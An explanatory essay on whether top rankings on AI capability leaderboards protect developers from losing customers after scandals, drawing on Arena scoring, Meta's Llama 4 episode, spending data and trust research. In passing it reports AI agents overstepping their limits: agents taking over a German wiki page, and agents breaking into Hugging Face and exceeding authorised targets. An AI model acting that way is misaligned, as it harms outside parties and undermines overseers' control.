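# Do AI capability rankings protect developers from the consequences of misconduct?

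## What would it mean for a ranking to shield a developer?

A capability ranking, or leaderboard, is a public ordering of AI models by test scores or by users' votes on which answer is better. Developers quote rankings when they launch a model. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that companies also use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. Several developers of highly ranked models have been through public scandals over their models' behavior or their own conduct.

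When a top-ranked developer keeps its customers after misconduct, they may have forgiven it because of its ranking. Or they may dislike the misconduct as much as they would from any other developer and still find the product worth having. Sales figures can look much alike in both cases, because the developer stays in the lead. But the misconduct costs the developer more in the second case, which gives it more commercial reason to behave.

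Five American companies matter most to the question. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta made the Llama models and now makes Muse. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was called xAI until July 2026, when it changed its name five months after merging with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*), and by the end of that month the company was recruiting resellers for Grok under that name (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*).

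### What a capability lead is

The best-known ranking by votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), from the bank MUFG, reproduces Arena's table for 8 April. Two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 held the top two places, with a Gemini model third, Grok 4.20 fourth and the best GPT model sixth. Other rankings pool test results, such as the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which combines nine evaluations into one number. An earlier version of that index ranked Claude Opus 5 first in August, with a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

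A developer's capability lead is the gap between its best model and its rivals' best model. This lead is less definite than a ranking suggests, because it depends on the task and the test set-up. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists separate boards for web development, agents and vision, so a company can lead on one and trail on another. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with one harness (the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own.

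Some of the error in rankings favors certain developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented that a handful of providers could test many private variants on Chatbot Arena and disclose only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Any study of whether a lead protects a developer therefore has to start from leads that developers helped produce.

### Three kinds of scandal

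A conduct scandal is a publicised case in which a model, or the company behind it, behaved in a way that most people thought wrong. A model that is merely weak does not count. The cases fall into three kinds:

- The model misbehaves: OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page and used it as a message board, an episode that Forlini (2026) recounts in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*.
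- The company makes a contested decision: OpenAI knew about the wiki incident and did not report it.
- The company misreports its results: Meta used different models for different benchmarks when it published Llama 4's scores, as its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, conceded in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

One episode can involve more than one kind of misconduct, as the wiki incident did, and customers may react differently to each. Someone who forgives an experimental system's misbehavior may not forgive the company for keeping quiet about it.

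Misreporting complicates this question because it damages a developer's ranking as well as its reputation. A lead can hardly protect a developer from the discovery that the lead was partly invented. LeCun said the results "were fudged a little bit", and a customer who hears that has reason to think less of both Meta and Llama 4. If the customer then leaves, it is hard to know whether the cause was Meta's dishonesty or disappointment with the model.

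Some cases are disputed. Forlini found that OpenAI had changed Astra's published metrics several times within hours of announcing the launch, in some cases substituting better numbers for Astra and worse ones for Anthropic's models. OpenAI called the process routine and noted that some of Astra's numbers had also got worse. Whether this counts as a scandal depends on who is judging, which is a problem for any study that needs to count scandals.

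### Attitudes and purchases

Whether a ranking shields a developer depends on what customers do. Polls are the easiest evidence to find on how people feel about AI companies, but they record attitudes rather than behavior.

Psychologists who study automation distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, and they can measure reliance by how far people shift their own estimates toward the advice. If someone guesses a price of $100, hears an AI suggest $200 and settles on $150, they gave the advice a weight of one half.

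Trust and reliance often occur together, but neither determines the other. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also warns that more trust does not necessarily bring more reliance, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust", in which people rely on a system that they trust very little or not at all.

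Many Americans use AI without fully trusting it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, 51% of adults said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% eleven months earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, a figure that had barely changed. That question was about the reliability of information, not the honesty of companies. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) is more relevant to companies, and reports that Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders but that many still use AI regularly. A fall in a company's approval after a scandal is therefore poor evidence that it lost customers, and steady use is poor evidence that anyone forgave it.

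Using a chatbot does not always mean paying for it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Presumably some of them use whatever their employer has bought, in which case the person who is angry about a scandal is not the person who signs the contract.

### A formula for the shield

The difference between a shield and the duller possibility fits in one line:

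change in demand = a + b × severity + c × capability lead + d × (severity × capability lead)

Demand is how strongly buyers prefer a developer to its competitors. Severity is how bad the scandal was, with zero meaning no scandal. The four letters stand for numbers that a researcher would estimate from data.

The term a is the change that a developer with no lead and no scandal would have seen. It matters because a growing market can hide a loss. Grok's features had about 89 million monthly users at the end of 2025 and about 117 million on 31 March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). The outcry over Grok's sexualised images of real people came between those dates. The outcry may still have reduced usage, since the number might have been higher without it.

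The term b is the usual effect of misconduct on demand, and it is negative because worse scandals reduce demand more. The term c is the effect on demand of being ahead in the rankings, whether or not there is a scandal that month.

The dispute is about the value of d. Combining the two terms that contain severity shows that the effect of each unit of scandal is b + d × lead. If d is zero, a scandal does the same damage to a developer far ahead as to one with no lead. A positive d means that each increase in lead cancels some of the damage, so the ranking shields the developer by reducing its loss from the same misconduct. d could also be negative, since buyers might expect more of the leader and punish it harder. Shielding differs from compensation, in which the developer suffers the full loss but stays ahead because its lead outweighs that loss.

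### An invented example

Suppose that there are only two suppliers and that every buyer picks one. Economists often model such a choice with a logit formula, in which a supplier's share of buyers depends on how much more useful its product seems than the other one:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−utility gap))

A gap of zero gives each supplier half the market. The numbers that follow are made up. A leader with a gap of 0.5 holds 62% of the market. If a scandal makes its product less attractive by 0.3, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and its share drops to 55%. If the same scandal hits a supplier with no lead, its gap goes from zero to −0.3 and its share drops from 50% to 43%.

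Both lost about seven points, so the leader took the full penalty and d is zero. The leader is still first after the scandal, and the other supplier is not, because the leader started with more goodwill. This is compensation, and it is the pattern people have in mind when they say that top developers get away with things. It is limited, since a second scandal of the same size would take the leader to −0.1, or about 47.5%, and out of first place.

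If the ranking does shield developers, with d at 0.4 and b still at −0.3, the leader's lead of 0.5 cancels 0.2 of the damage from a scandal of severity 1. The remaining 0.1 lowers its share from 62% to 60%. The supplier with no lead still falls to 43%. With these numbers, a lead of 0.75 would cancel all the damage from a scandal of any size, and a developer that far ahead would have no commercial reason to avoid one.

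Comparing raw market shares can make a dominant supplier look shielded when it is not. A supplier with a utility gap of 3 holds 95% of buyers, and a scandal that reduces that gap by the full 0.3 takes it to just under 94%. It loses less than two points where the others lost seven, even though its buyers minded just as much, because hardly any of them were close enough to indifference for the scandal to change their choice. A researcher can avoid this error by converting each share back into a utility gap, using the natural logarithm of the share divided by the rest of the market, and estimating d on that scale.

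### Other reasons for coming through unharmed

Shielding and compensation are two of at least six explanations for why a developer seems to suffer nothing after a scandal. Four others are that buyers never noticed the scandal, that they could not leave, that rivals had scandals of their own, and that a new model came out at the same time.

Many buyers probably never notice a developer's misconduct. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 53% of adults said that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, and following the news about one company's agents takes more interest than that. A survey could ask customers whether they had heard of the incident and match their answers to what they went on to buy. If rankings do shield developers, customers who had heard should still stay, and more of them should stay with a leader than with a laggard. But a famous developer's misconduct probably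 gets more press coverage, so its loss of customers would look large because of the publicity, and a real shield could go undetected.

Customers may stay with a developer after a scandal because of switching costs, which are the money, work and risk involved in replacing a supplier. New customers have nothing to replace, so if the developer keeps its old customers but wins a smaller share of new ones, lock-in is the more likely explanation. Contract renewal dates offer a similar test because customers can leave more easily then. Many companies also pay for several AI suppliers at once (multihoming), so they can punish one by spending less on it without dropping it. Adoption data alone would not show this, because the developer's adoption share (the percentage of firms that pay it) would stay the same while its spend share (the percentage of the money it receives) fell.

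When rivals have scandals at the same time, their relative positions can stay the same. In the invented market, if both suppliers lose 0.3, the gap stays at 0.5 and the leader keeps its 62%. Something similar may have happened in September 2026. In the week the wiki incident became public, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is acting responsibly", as Forlini reports. A buyer who wanted to leave OpenAI on principle had no obviously responsible alternative. Researchers could look for the damage by checking whether buyers gave up AI products altogether or moved to an uninvolved supplier, and by studying scandals that affected only one company in an otherwise quiet month.

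Model releases in those same days make the comparison much harder to interpret. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reports that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within one week. OpenAI promoted its model, Astra, for more than capability. *GPT-6 Astra* calls it the company's most aligned model, meaning the one that best does what people intend. In a new test prompted by an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the previous model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Customers who stayed with OpenAI that month might have overlooked the wiki incident, wanted the stronger model, or believed that the problem was fixed. Daily figures would help a little in separating these explanations, but it would help more to study scandals that happened well away from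 any launch.

Even with those four out of the way, one scandal at one leading developer is not enough to distinguish a shield from compensation, because the effects of b and d are added together. Separating them takes at least four observations: a leader and a developer with no lead, each in a quiet month and in a month with an equally severe scandal. Subtracting the quiet month from the bad one for each developer removes a and c. Subtracting the result for the developer with no lead from the leader's then leaves only d × severity × lead.

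In practice the square is hard to fill because there are few leading developers, no two scandals are equally bad, and someone has to score the severity without seeing the sales figures. Random error in the measured lead also tends to pull the estimate of d towards zero, so a study that finds no shield may have used a poor ranking.

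## How does a high ranking turn into customers?

A ranking can protect a developer only if buyers act on it, so the effect of a capability lead on demand (the term c in the formula) needs separate evidence. A test or a vote produces a score, a website publishes the rank, and journalists and software developers spread the news. Some of the people who hear it try the model. Fewer make it their usual choice or use a product whose maker has made it the default, and some of them pay. Other customers start using the model without having looked at a ranking.

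### How votes become a score

Arena has to turn votes between pairs of unnamed models into a single score for each model. Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* explains. Arena therefore uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. The scores work like Elo ratings in chess. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is

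chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

where the lead is A's score minus B's. With a lead of 20 points the power of ten comes to about 0.89, so A should win about 53% of comparisons. The lower-ranked model would still win 47 votes in every 100. Even a 100-point lead means winning only 64%.

The Elo formula is the logit formula for market share on a different scale. Twenty Elo points equal a utility gap of about 0.12, so the hypothetical leader with a gap of 0.5 would be about 87 points ahead. Real buyers also care about price, speed and what their colleagues use, so Elo scores alone are not a reliable guide to market share.

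Small leads can also be due to luck. Arena's rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the board. With exactly 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the usual 95% margin of error on a model's win rate is about three percentage points, or just over 20 Elo points. A 20-point lead could therefore be chance, although most models collect more votes than the minimum. One model that was entered twice received scores of 1069 and 1054, and Arena replied that this was within the expected noise. Rank alone doesn't show this uncertainty or the size of a lead, since first and fourth place could be 5 points apart or 100.

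### Fixed tests and composite indexes

In a fixed test, every model gets the same questions, and a program or a person marks the answers against a standard, so the result doesn't depend on whether voters like a chatty tone. But developers can train on similar or leaked questions, and a test stops separating the best models once they all get nearly everything right. Voting always uses fresh questions, but voters may reward a pleasant answer that is wrong.

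A composite index reduces the influence of any one test's quirks. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used a version of the Artificial Analysis index that combined eight tests, including graduate-level science questions, coding problems, instruction-following and reasoning over long documents. They caution that a rise from 20 to 21 on the index may not be worth the same as a rise from 60 to 61. This is also a problem for the shield formula, which treats every point of lead as equally valuable.

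An index can also miss differences that matter greatly to a particular buyer. Demirer and colleagues found that models with similar scores were often the most popular choices for different kinds of work. Suppose two models have the same index score, but one is much better at the research reports a company needs. If the company chose by the index alone, it would have no reason to prefer that model.

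### From attention to a trial

*The Leaderboard Illusion* credits Arena with "enormous sway" over the media and the industry, but it is hard to say how many people try a model because they read that it ranked first. There is better data on the next step, when people start using the model.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through a single connection. Switching models there takes little work, so its customers should respond to a new top-ranked model faster than almost anyone else. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gained users quickly and that their usage stabilized within weeks. Some releases mainly attracted new users, while others mainly drew users away from existing models.

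Demirer and colleagues, whose study supersedes that one, tracked usage through 2025 in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that customers pay for. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60% of all usage, and none had existed in February. The leading model typically kept the lead for only a few months.

Individual releases give more mixed evidence that customers move to the top-ranked model. The researchers plotted usage for 20 days on either side of each launch. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was one of the best models available. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed, so the new model's users were mostly existing Anthropic customers.

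Gemini 2.0 Flash had come out earlier that month and was not among the most capable models, but it was fast and cheap. It became popular without visibly taking usage from other models, and total usage grew. Grok Code Fast 1, another fast and cheap model, lifted xAI's share in late August while Google's and Anthropic's shares shrank. None of these comparisons had a control group, and the method assumes that nothing else disturbed the market in those weeks, which was a big assumption even in 2025.

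Most customers do not use the most capable model. On the index as Demirer and colleagues scale it, the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. The average score of the model used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A lead on the index is probably worth more with programmers than with people who translate documents, so any protection it gives a developer after a scandal should also be stronger among programmers. A study that pooled all customers could miss protection that exists only among programmers.

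### Defaults and habits

Companies try a model much more often than they switch to it. Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that use models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The proportion using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those using several sent over 90% of their usage to one. The researchers interpret this as companies experimenting with other models.

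Customers can also keep using old versions after better ones appear. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined requests to openly downloadable models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that customers were still using older DeepSeek and Qwen versions alongside their successors. They suggest that a company may stay with a version because it has already tested its software with it, adjusted its prompts to suit it and worked out the costs, but they note that a snapshot cannot prove this. If they are right, a developer that falls in the rankings loses customers only after a delay, and the same would happen after a scandal. Someone who looked only at the first few weeks after a scandal could wrongly conclude that customers had forgiven the developer.

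Consumers have defaults too. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* found that most consumers still chose ChatGPT when given a choice, with Gemini a strong second, although the best GPT model ranked sixth in Arena's April 2026 table. ChatGPT had been famous for more than three years by then, and people who have used a product for that long may not need a ranking to choose it.

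Google can reach people through products they already use. At the start of 2026, it began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Someone who starts using Gemini because it can read their email did not choose it for its test scores. Such users could make it look as if a high ranking protects a developer when the protection comes from its other products.

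### What card payments show

The best evidence on the last step, payment, comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026, and identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The records came from the payments company Fiserv, for which one of the four researchers is a paid consultant. To be fairly sure of seeing each person's main card, the researchers kept only months in which that person made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

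Only 2.9% of these consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' services in April 2026. Of all these consumers, 2.4% paid for OpenAI's services and 0.5% for Anthropic's, and some paid for both. The figures exclude free users and employer-paid accounts, and may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores.

Most subscribers leave within a year. Depending on the company, between 20% and 45% were still paying after twelve months, compared with about 70% for Netflix and Spotify in the same data. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which kept the most, retained 77% of first-time subscribers after one month, 65% after three, 55% after six and about 45% after twelve.

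Ordinary cancellations can be mistaken for the effect of a scandal. Out of 100 new OpenAI subscribers, 23 leave in the first month and only about 10 in the second half of the year. A successful launch brings in many new subscribers, so cancellations rise a month later even if the company has done nothing wrong. If a scandal breaks that month, people will blame it for those cancellations. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing people who subscribed a given time before the launch with people who subscribed equally long before an earlier launch that no scandal followed.

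Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026) reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the proportion of users who switched to it from other companies or renewed rose by about 25% that month and 23% the next. This is the most direct sign that a better model wins paying customers, but a release brings advertising, press coverage and new features as well as a new place in the rankings.

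Anthropic's share of consumers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6. But the model may not explain the whole rise, because the outcry over Grok's sexualised images happened in roughly the same months, and some of the new subscribers might have left Grok in disgust. Card records show that someone stopped paying one company and started paying another, but not why. Still, if they showed that Grok's long-standing subscribers cancelled unusually often in those months, and that similar subscribers to other services did not, the scandal would be a likely cause.

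The researchers also built an economic model of how people choose between the services. They used it to estimate how much each person values AI in general, how much they value each company's service, and whether a second subscription is worth more or less to someone who already has one. General taste for AI mattered much more than attachment to any company, and people who valued ChatGPT also tended to value Claude. A 10% price rise would reduce demand for a service by about 46%, which suggests that few customers feel locked in.

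Switching costs do little to explain why consumers stay with a developer after a scandal. Someone who disapproves of OpenAI can move to Claude for a similar price and lose little. Someone who stays probably has not heard about the misconduct or does not mind it enough to make even a small effort. Close substitutes also limit how much a better model can make up for misconduct. Egan and colleagues think a company could gain lasting market power if its rivals could not match its quality, but the best models have so far converged, and a lead of a few months cannot offset misconduct for long.

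App-store data suggest a different pattern. A paper on the site of the University of Maryland's Smith School used worldwide figures for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and there was little sign that leading apps took users from each other. The two findings can both be true. People can add a second free app without deleting the first, but someone with $20 a month to spend may have to choose. Free users might therefore show disapproval by opening an app less often, which download counts would not reveal.

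### Does money follow capability?

Businesses spend far more on AI than individual subscribers do, and the investment firm Menlo Ventures says that among businesses, for now, "money follows capability". Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), its report on business spending, puts the total spent on using AI at $177 billion by September, up from $33 billion a year earlier. The companies that build the most advanced models took 69% of that money, up from 50% the year before. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which comes out best in its figures, and this is a reason to check the claim against rankings that Menlo did not produce.

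The table shows each developer's share of business spending on APIs, which companies use to build models into their own software, alongside its best position in the Arena rankings for 8 April 2026. The spending shares come from Menlo, and the rankings come from an Arena table that the bank MUFG reproduced.

| Company | Spend share, 2025 | Spend share, 2026 | Best Arena rank, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
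| Anthropic | 40% | 55% | 1st |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% | 6th |
| Google | 21% | 9% | 3rd |

Anthropic fits the claim, but Google does not. Google ranked above OpenAI that day, yet it lost more than half its share while OpenAI's grew. One day's ranking is weak evidence about a year of spending, and the gaps between the places may have been small. Still, Google was clearly not a laggard losing customers to something obviously better.

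Google's fall partly reflects how share is measured. It had just over 40% of usage on OpenRouter in mid-2025, helped by cheap models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which bring in less money per token. Open-source models show the same gap between usage and spending, with 19% of usage in Menlo's figures and 4% of spending. Google's revenue may also have risen while its share fell. If API spending grew as fast as the whole market, about 5.4 times, Google's income from it would have more than doubled.

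Which capabilities businesses pay for may also matter. Coding is the largest market for AI applications in Menlo's figures, at $34 billion, and the AI companies' own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. On OpenRouter, traffic from agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) tripled in the week after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Arena's general table mostly reflects which answers people like in conversation, so a model could rank high there but be a poor choice for a company that wants an agent to repair its software.

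So spending may follow coding ability, but that is a narrower claim, and it is easy to make after the fact because someone can find a test won by whichever company sells the most. A fair check would pick the test in advance and see whether changes in its rankings came before changes in spending. It would also have to account for discounts, existing cloud contracts and the other things companies look for in a supplier.

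### When the ranking is the scandal

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4. A version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on Arena, then called LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many people assumed it was the one they could download. When they tried the public version, they noticed that it lacked the experimental version's lively, emoji-filled answers.

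LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. It said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta said it had tuned the version for conversation and that it often tries different variants. AINews reported that LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

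*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month and argued that the problem went well beyond one entry. It examined two million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of its researchers were from Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Besides Meta's 27 private variants, it found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the user comparison data, while 83 openly downloadable models together had received about 30%. It also found that Arena had quietly retired 205 models, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

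Private testing can raise a score in two ways, and separating them clarifies the argument between the researchers and Arena. The first is luck. If a company enters 27 equally good variants and each gets 1,000 votes, chance will scatter their scores, and the highest will be about 22 points too high on average. If the company publishes only that variant, it will appear to have a lead that it doesn't have. Arena estimated a smaller effect, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead would mean winning just under 52% of comparisons.

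The other way is to tune the model to what Arena's voters like. New votes do not correct for that, because the new voters like the same things. In an experiment for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from nothing to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. Arena's team also defended tuning in principle, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences.

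That is partly right, since a model that people enjoy using is better in one respect. But Llama 4's fall in the rankings was too large to be luck. Even if the tuning improved the model, the people who downloaded Llama 4 did not benefit from it, because they got a different model from the one voters had liked.

Arena's rules as of April 2026 address that problem. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. Scores from anonymous testing count as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. It did not accept the paper's main demands to publish every score and limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time, so developers may still test several variants without disclosing the weak ones.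 The new rules should remove most of the luck from a lead, but developers can still tune their models to appeal to voters.

It is unclear whether Meta lost users because it had misled them or because Llama 4 was weak. On OpenRouter, its models had led some categories of use earlier in the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, and Meta remained a small supplier through 2025, with between 1% and 10% of usage. The two causes are hard to separate because people learned about the misleading entry and the disappointing model within days of each other, and rivals were improving at the same time.

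Usage of Meta's older models, such as Llama 3, could show whether customers were punishing Meta or only disliked Llama 4. The scandal didn't change Llama 3's capabilities, so customers who wanted to punish Meta should have left it faster than they left other models of the same age. Customers who only disliked Llama 4 should have ignored it and kept using Llama 3 until something better came along. OpenRouter publishes usage for each model, so a researcher with daily figures for April 2025 could make the comparison.

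## Why might people judge a capable developer more leniently?

Llama 4 gave customers reason to doubt both Meta's honesty and its skill. Psychologists who study trust treat these as separate judgments, which suggests several ways a high ranking could soften people's reaction to misconduct, as well as ways it could make the reaction worse.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Most of this research builds on the model in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and they distinguish it from trustworthiness, which has three parts. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much that party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it. Integrity is sticking to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

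A capability ranking is evidence of ability only in the domain that the test covers. It doesn't show whether a developer would own up to an incident. After a scandal, someone could therefore decide that a company is unprincipled and still rely on it because it is so good at the job. That person would be letting the company's ability compensate for its lack of integrity. Ability would act as a shield only if high ability also made the loss of integrity matter less.

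The 1995 article was theoretical. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tested the model in a 14-month field study of employees' trust in their top managers. Trust rose when the organization introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, and employees' views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link between the new system and trust. This supports the model's division of trustworthiness into those three parts. But the study examined how trust is built, so it can't show how people weigh ability against integrity after someone misbehaves.

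### Honest mistakes and dishonest acts

People read more into a single failure of integrity than into a single failure of competence. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain this in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* with an older theory of how people infer character from behavior. People assume that anyone can perform badly on occasion but that only a skilled person can perform brilliantly, so one success counts for a lot and one failure for little. They judge honesty the other way round, because they assume that dishonest people behave honestly when it suits them but that honest people never steal. A single theft can therefore outweigh years of good conduct.

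Kim and colleagues tested this idea by asking 200 students, most of them graduate business students, to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter raised an allegation that, in her last job, the candidate had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in others of understating the gains on purpose. She then either apologized and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

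An apology generally worked better when she was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of acting intentionally. This pattern appeared in the students' ratings of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or in a general measure of willingness to take a risk on her.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent, and the pattern held on four of the five measures. When she was guilty of deliberate misfiling, she fared almost as well on most measures if she had lied about it as if she had confessed.

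An AI company that calls a model's misbehavior a technical fault is presenting it as a failure of competence. If the company also announces a fix, it is promising to improve, which is what makes an apology work for this kind of failure. A high ranking should help, because it is public evidence of skill and makes the incident look like an exception. A developer with a poor record could issue the same statement and benefit less. By this reasoning, the ranking protects the leader (d is positive), at least for incidents that people accept as accidents.

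That is an extrapolation, since Kim and colleagues never varied the candidate's skill as an accountant. It could also fail, because the more skilled a company appears, the harder it is to believe that it didn't foresee the problem. Customers who conclude that it knew and released the model anyway will see a failure of integrity. A technical fault also can't explain OpenAI's silence about the wiki incident.

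In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) report two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which declining to comment was a suboptimal response to both sorts of accusation. Silence doesn't dispute guilt, as a denial does, or promise improvement, as an apology does.

These findings concern individuals, but there is some evidence that people judge companies similarly. Fuoli et al. (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology*, ran an experiment about a company accused of corruption and found that denial repaired trust better than apology, even when the evidence of guilt was strong. ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) describes a field study that compared companies' responses to crises with the media coverage each received over the next seven days. One of the researchers explained that an apology can backfire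 because the company has "just admitted that I lacked integrity". However, a week of media coverage is only weak evidence of how a company's sales will change over a year.

The accountant experiments also have limits. The students had no history with the candidate, while many ChatGPT users have years of experience with OpenAI. Kim and colleagues also compared the first experiment with a pilot study and found that trust after an apology or a denial was generally still lower than before the allegation.

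### Condemning the act and buying the product

Customers can buy from a company they think poorly of. In *Tip of the Hat, Wag of the Finger*, Bhattacharjee, Berman and Reed (2013) proposed that people often engage in moral decoupling, separating their judgment of someone's performance from their judgment of that person's morality. In moral rationalization, by contrast, people excuse the act by persuading themselves that it was not so bad. Someone who decouples can call a chief executive's behavior disgraceful but consider it irrelevant to the quality of the company's laptops.

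In their most relevant experiment, 121 students, staff and local residents first read statements in favor of judging performance separately from morality, statements excusing immoral acts, or statements about humor. Then, in what looked like an unrelated study, they read about the visionary head of a popular electronics company who had supported racist and sexist hiring policies. The table shows their average answers.

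| Statements read first | Likelihood of staying a customer (0–100) | CEO's performance (1–7) | Immorality of his actions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep morality and performance apart | 75 | 5.82 | 6.22 |
| Excuse immoral acts | 74 | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Humor | 58 | 4.64 | 6.45 |

About as many people remained customers under either line of reasoning, but only the excuses made the policies seem less wrong. Sales figures therefore can't show which one people are using, though a poll on the company's conduct might. Navigator Research found that Americans tend to dislike AI companies but use their products anyway, which could reflect decoupling or a lack of better alternatives.

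The statements gave participants the arguments, so this experiment can't show how often people decouple on their own. In another of the studies, 62 participants chose the argument closest to their own view of a baseball player or governor who had broken the rules. All the options favored the wrongdoer, and 65% chose decoupling over an excuse. The researchers also had coders rate 124 online comments about the golfer Tiger Woods, written after he admitted to affairs. Of these, 59% separated his golf from his morality at least somewhat and 63% excused him at least somewhat, and separation was the better predictor of support for him. None of these studies involved anyone spending money.

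People find it harder to separate their judgment of someone's performance from their judgment of that person's morality when the misconduct bears on the job. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked 89 people about a baseball player or a governor who had either taken steroids or evaded taxes. Support for the player averaged 4.62 out of 7 after tax evasion and 3.19 after steroid use. The pattern reversed for the governor, whose support averaged 3.48 after tax evasion and 4.85 after steroid use.

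Decoupling should protect a developer better when the company misbehaves in a way unrelated to its product than when its model misbehaves. An AI agent that breaks into somebody else's computer while carrying out a task is like the player on steroids, because the misconduct is part of how the product performs. A chief executive's political donations are more like the player's taxes. The accountant experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since people can see a model's misbehavior as an honest mistake but can't see a deliberate decision by executives that way.

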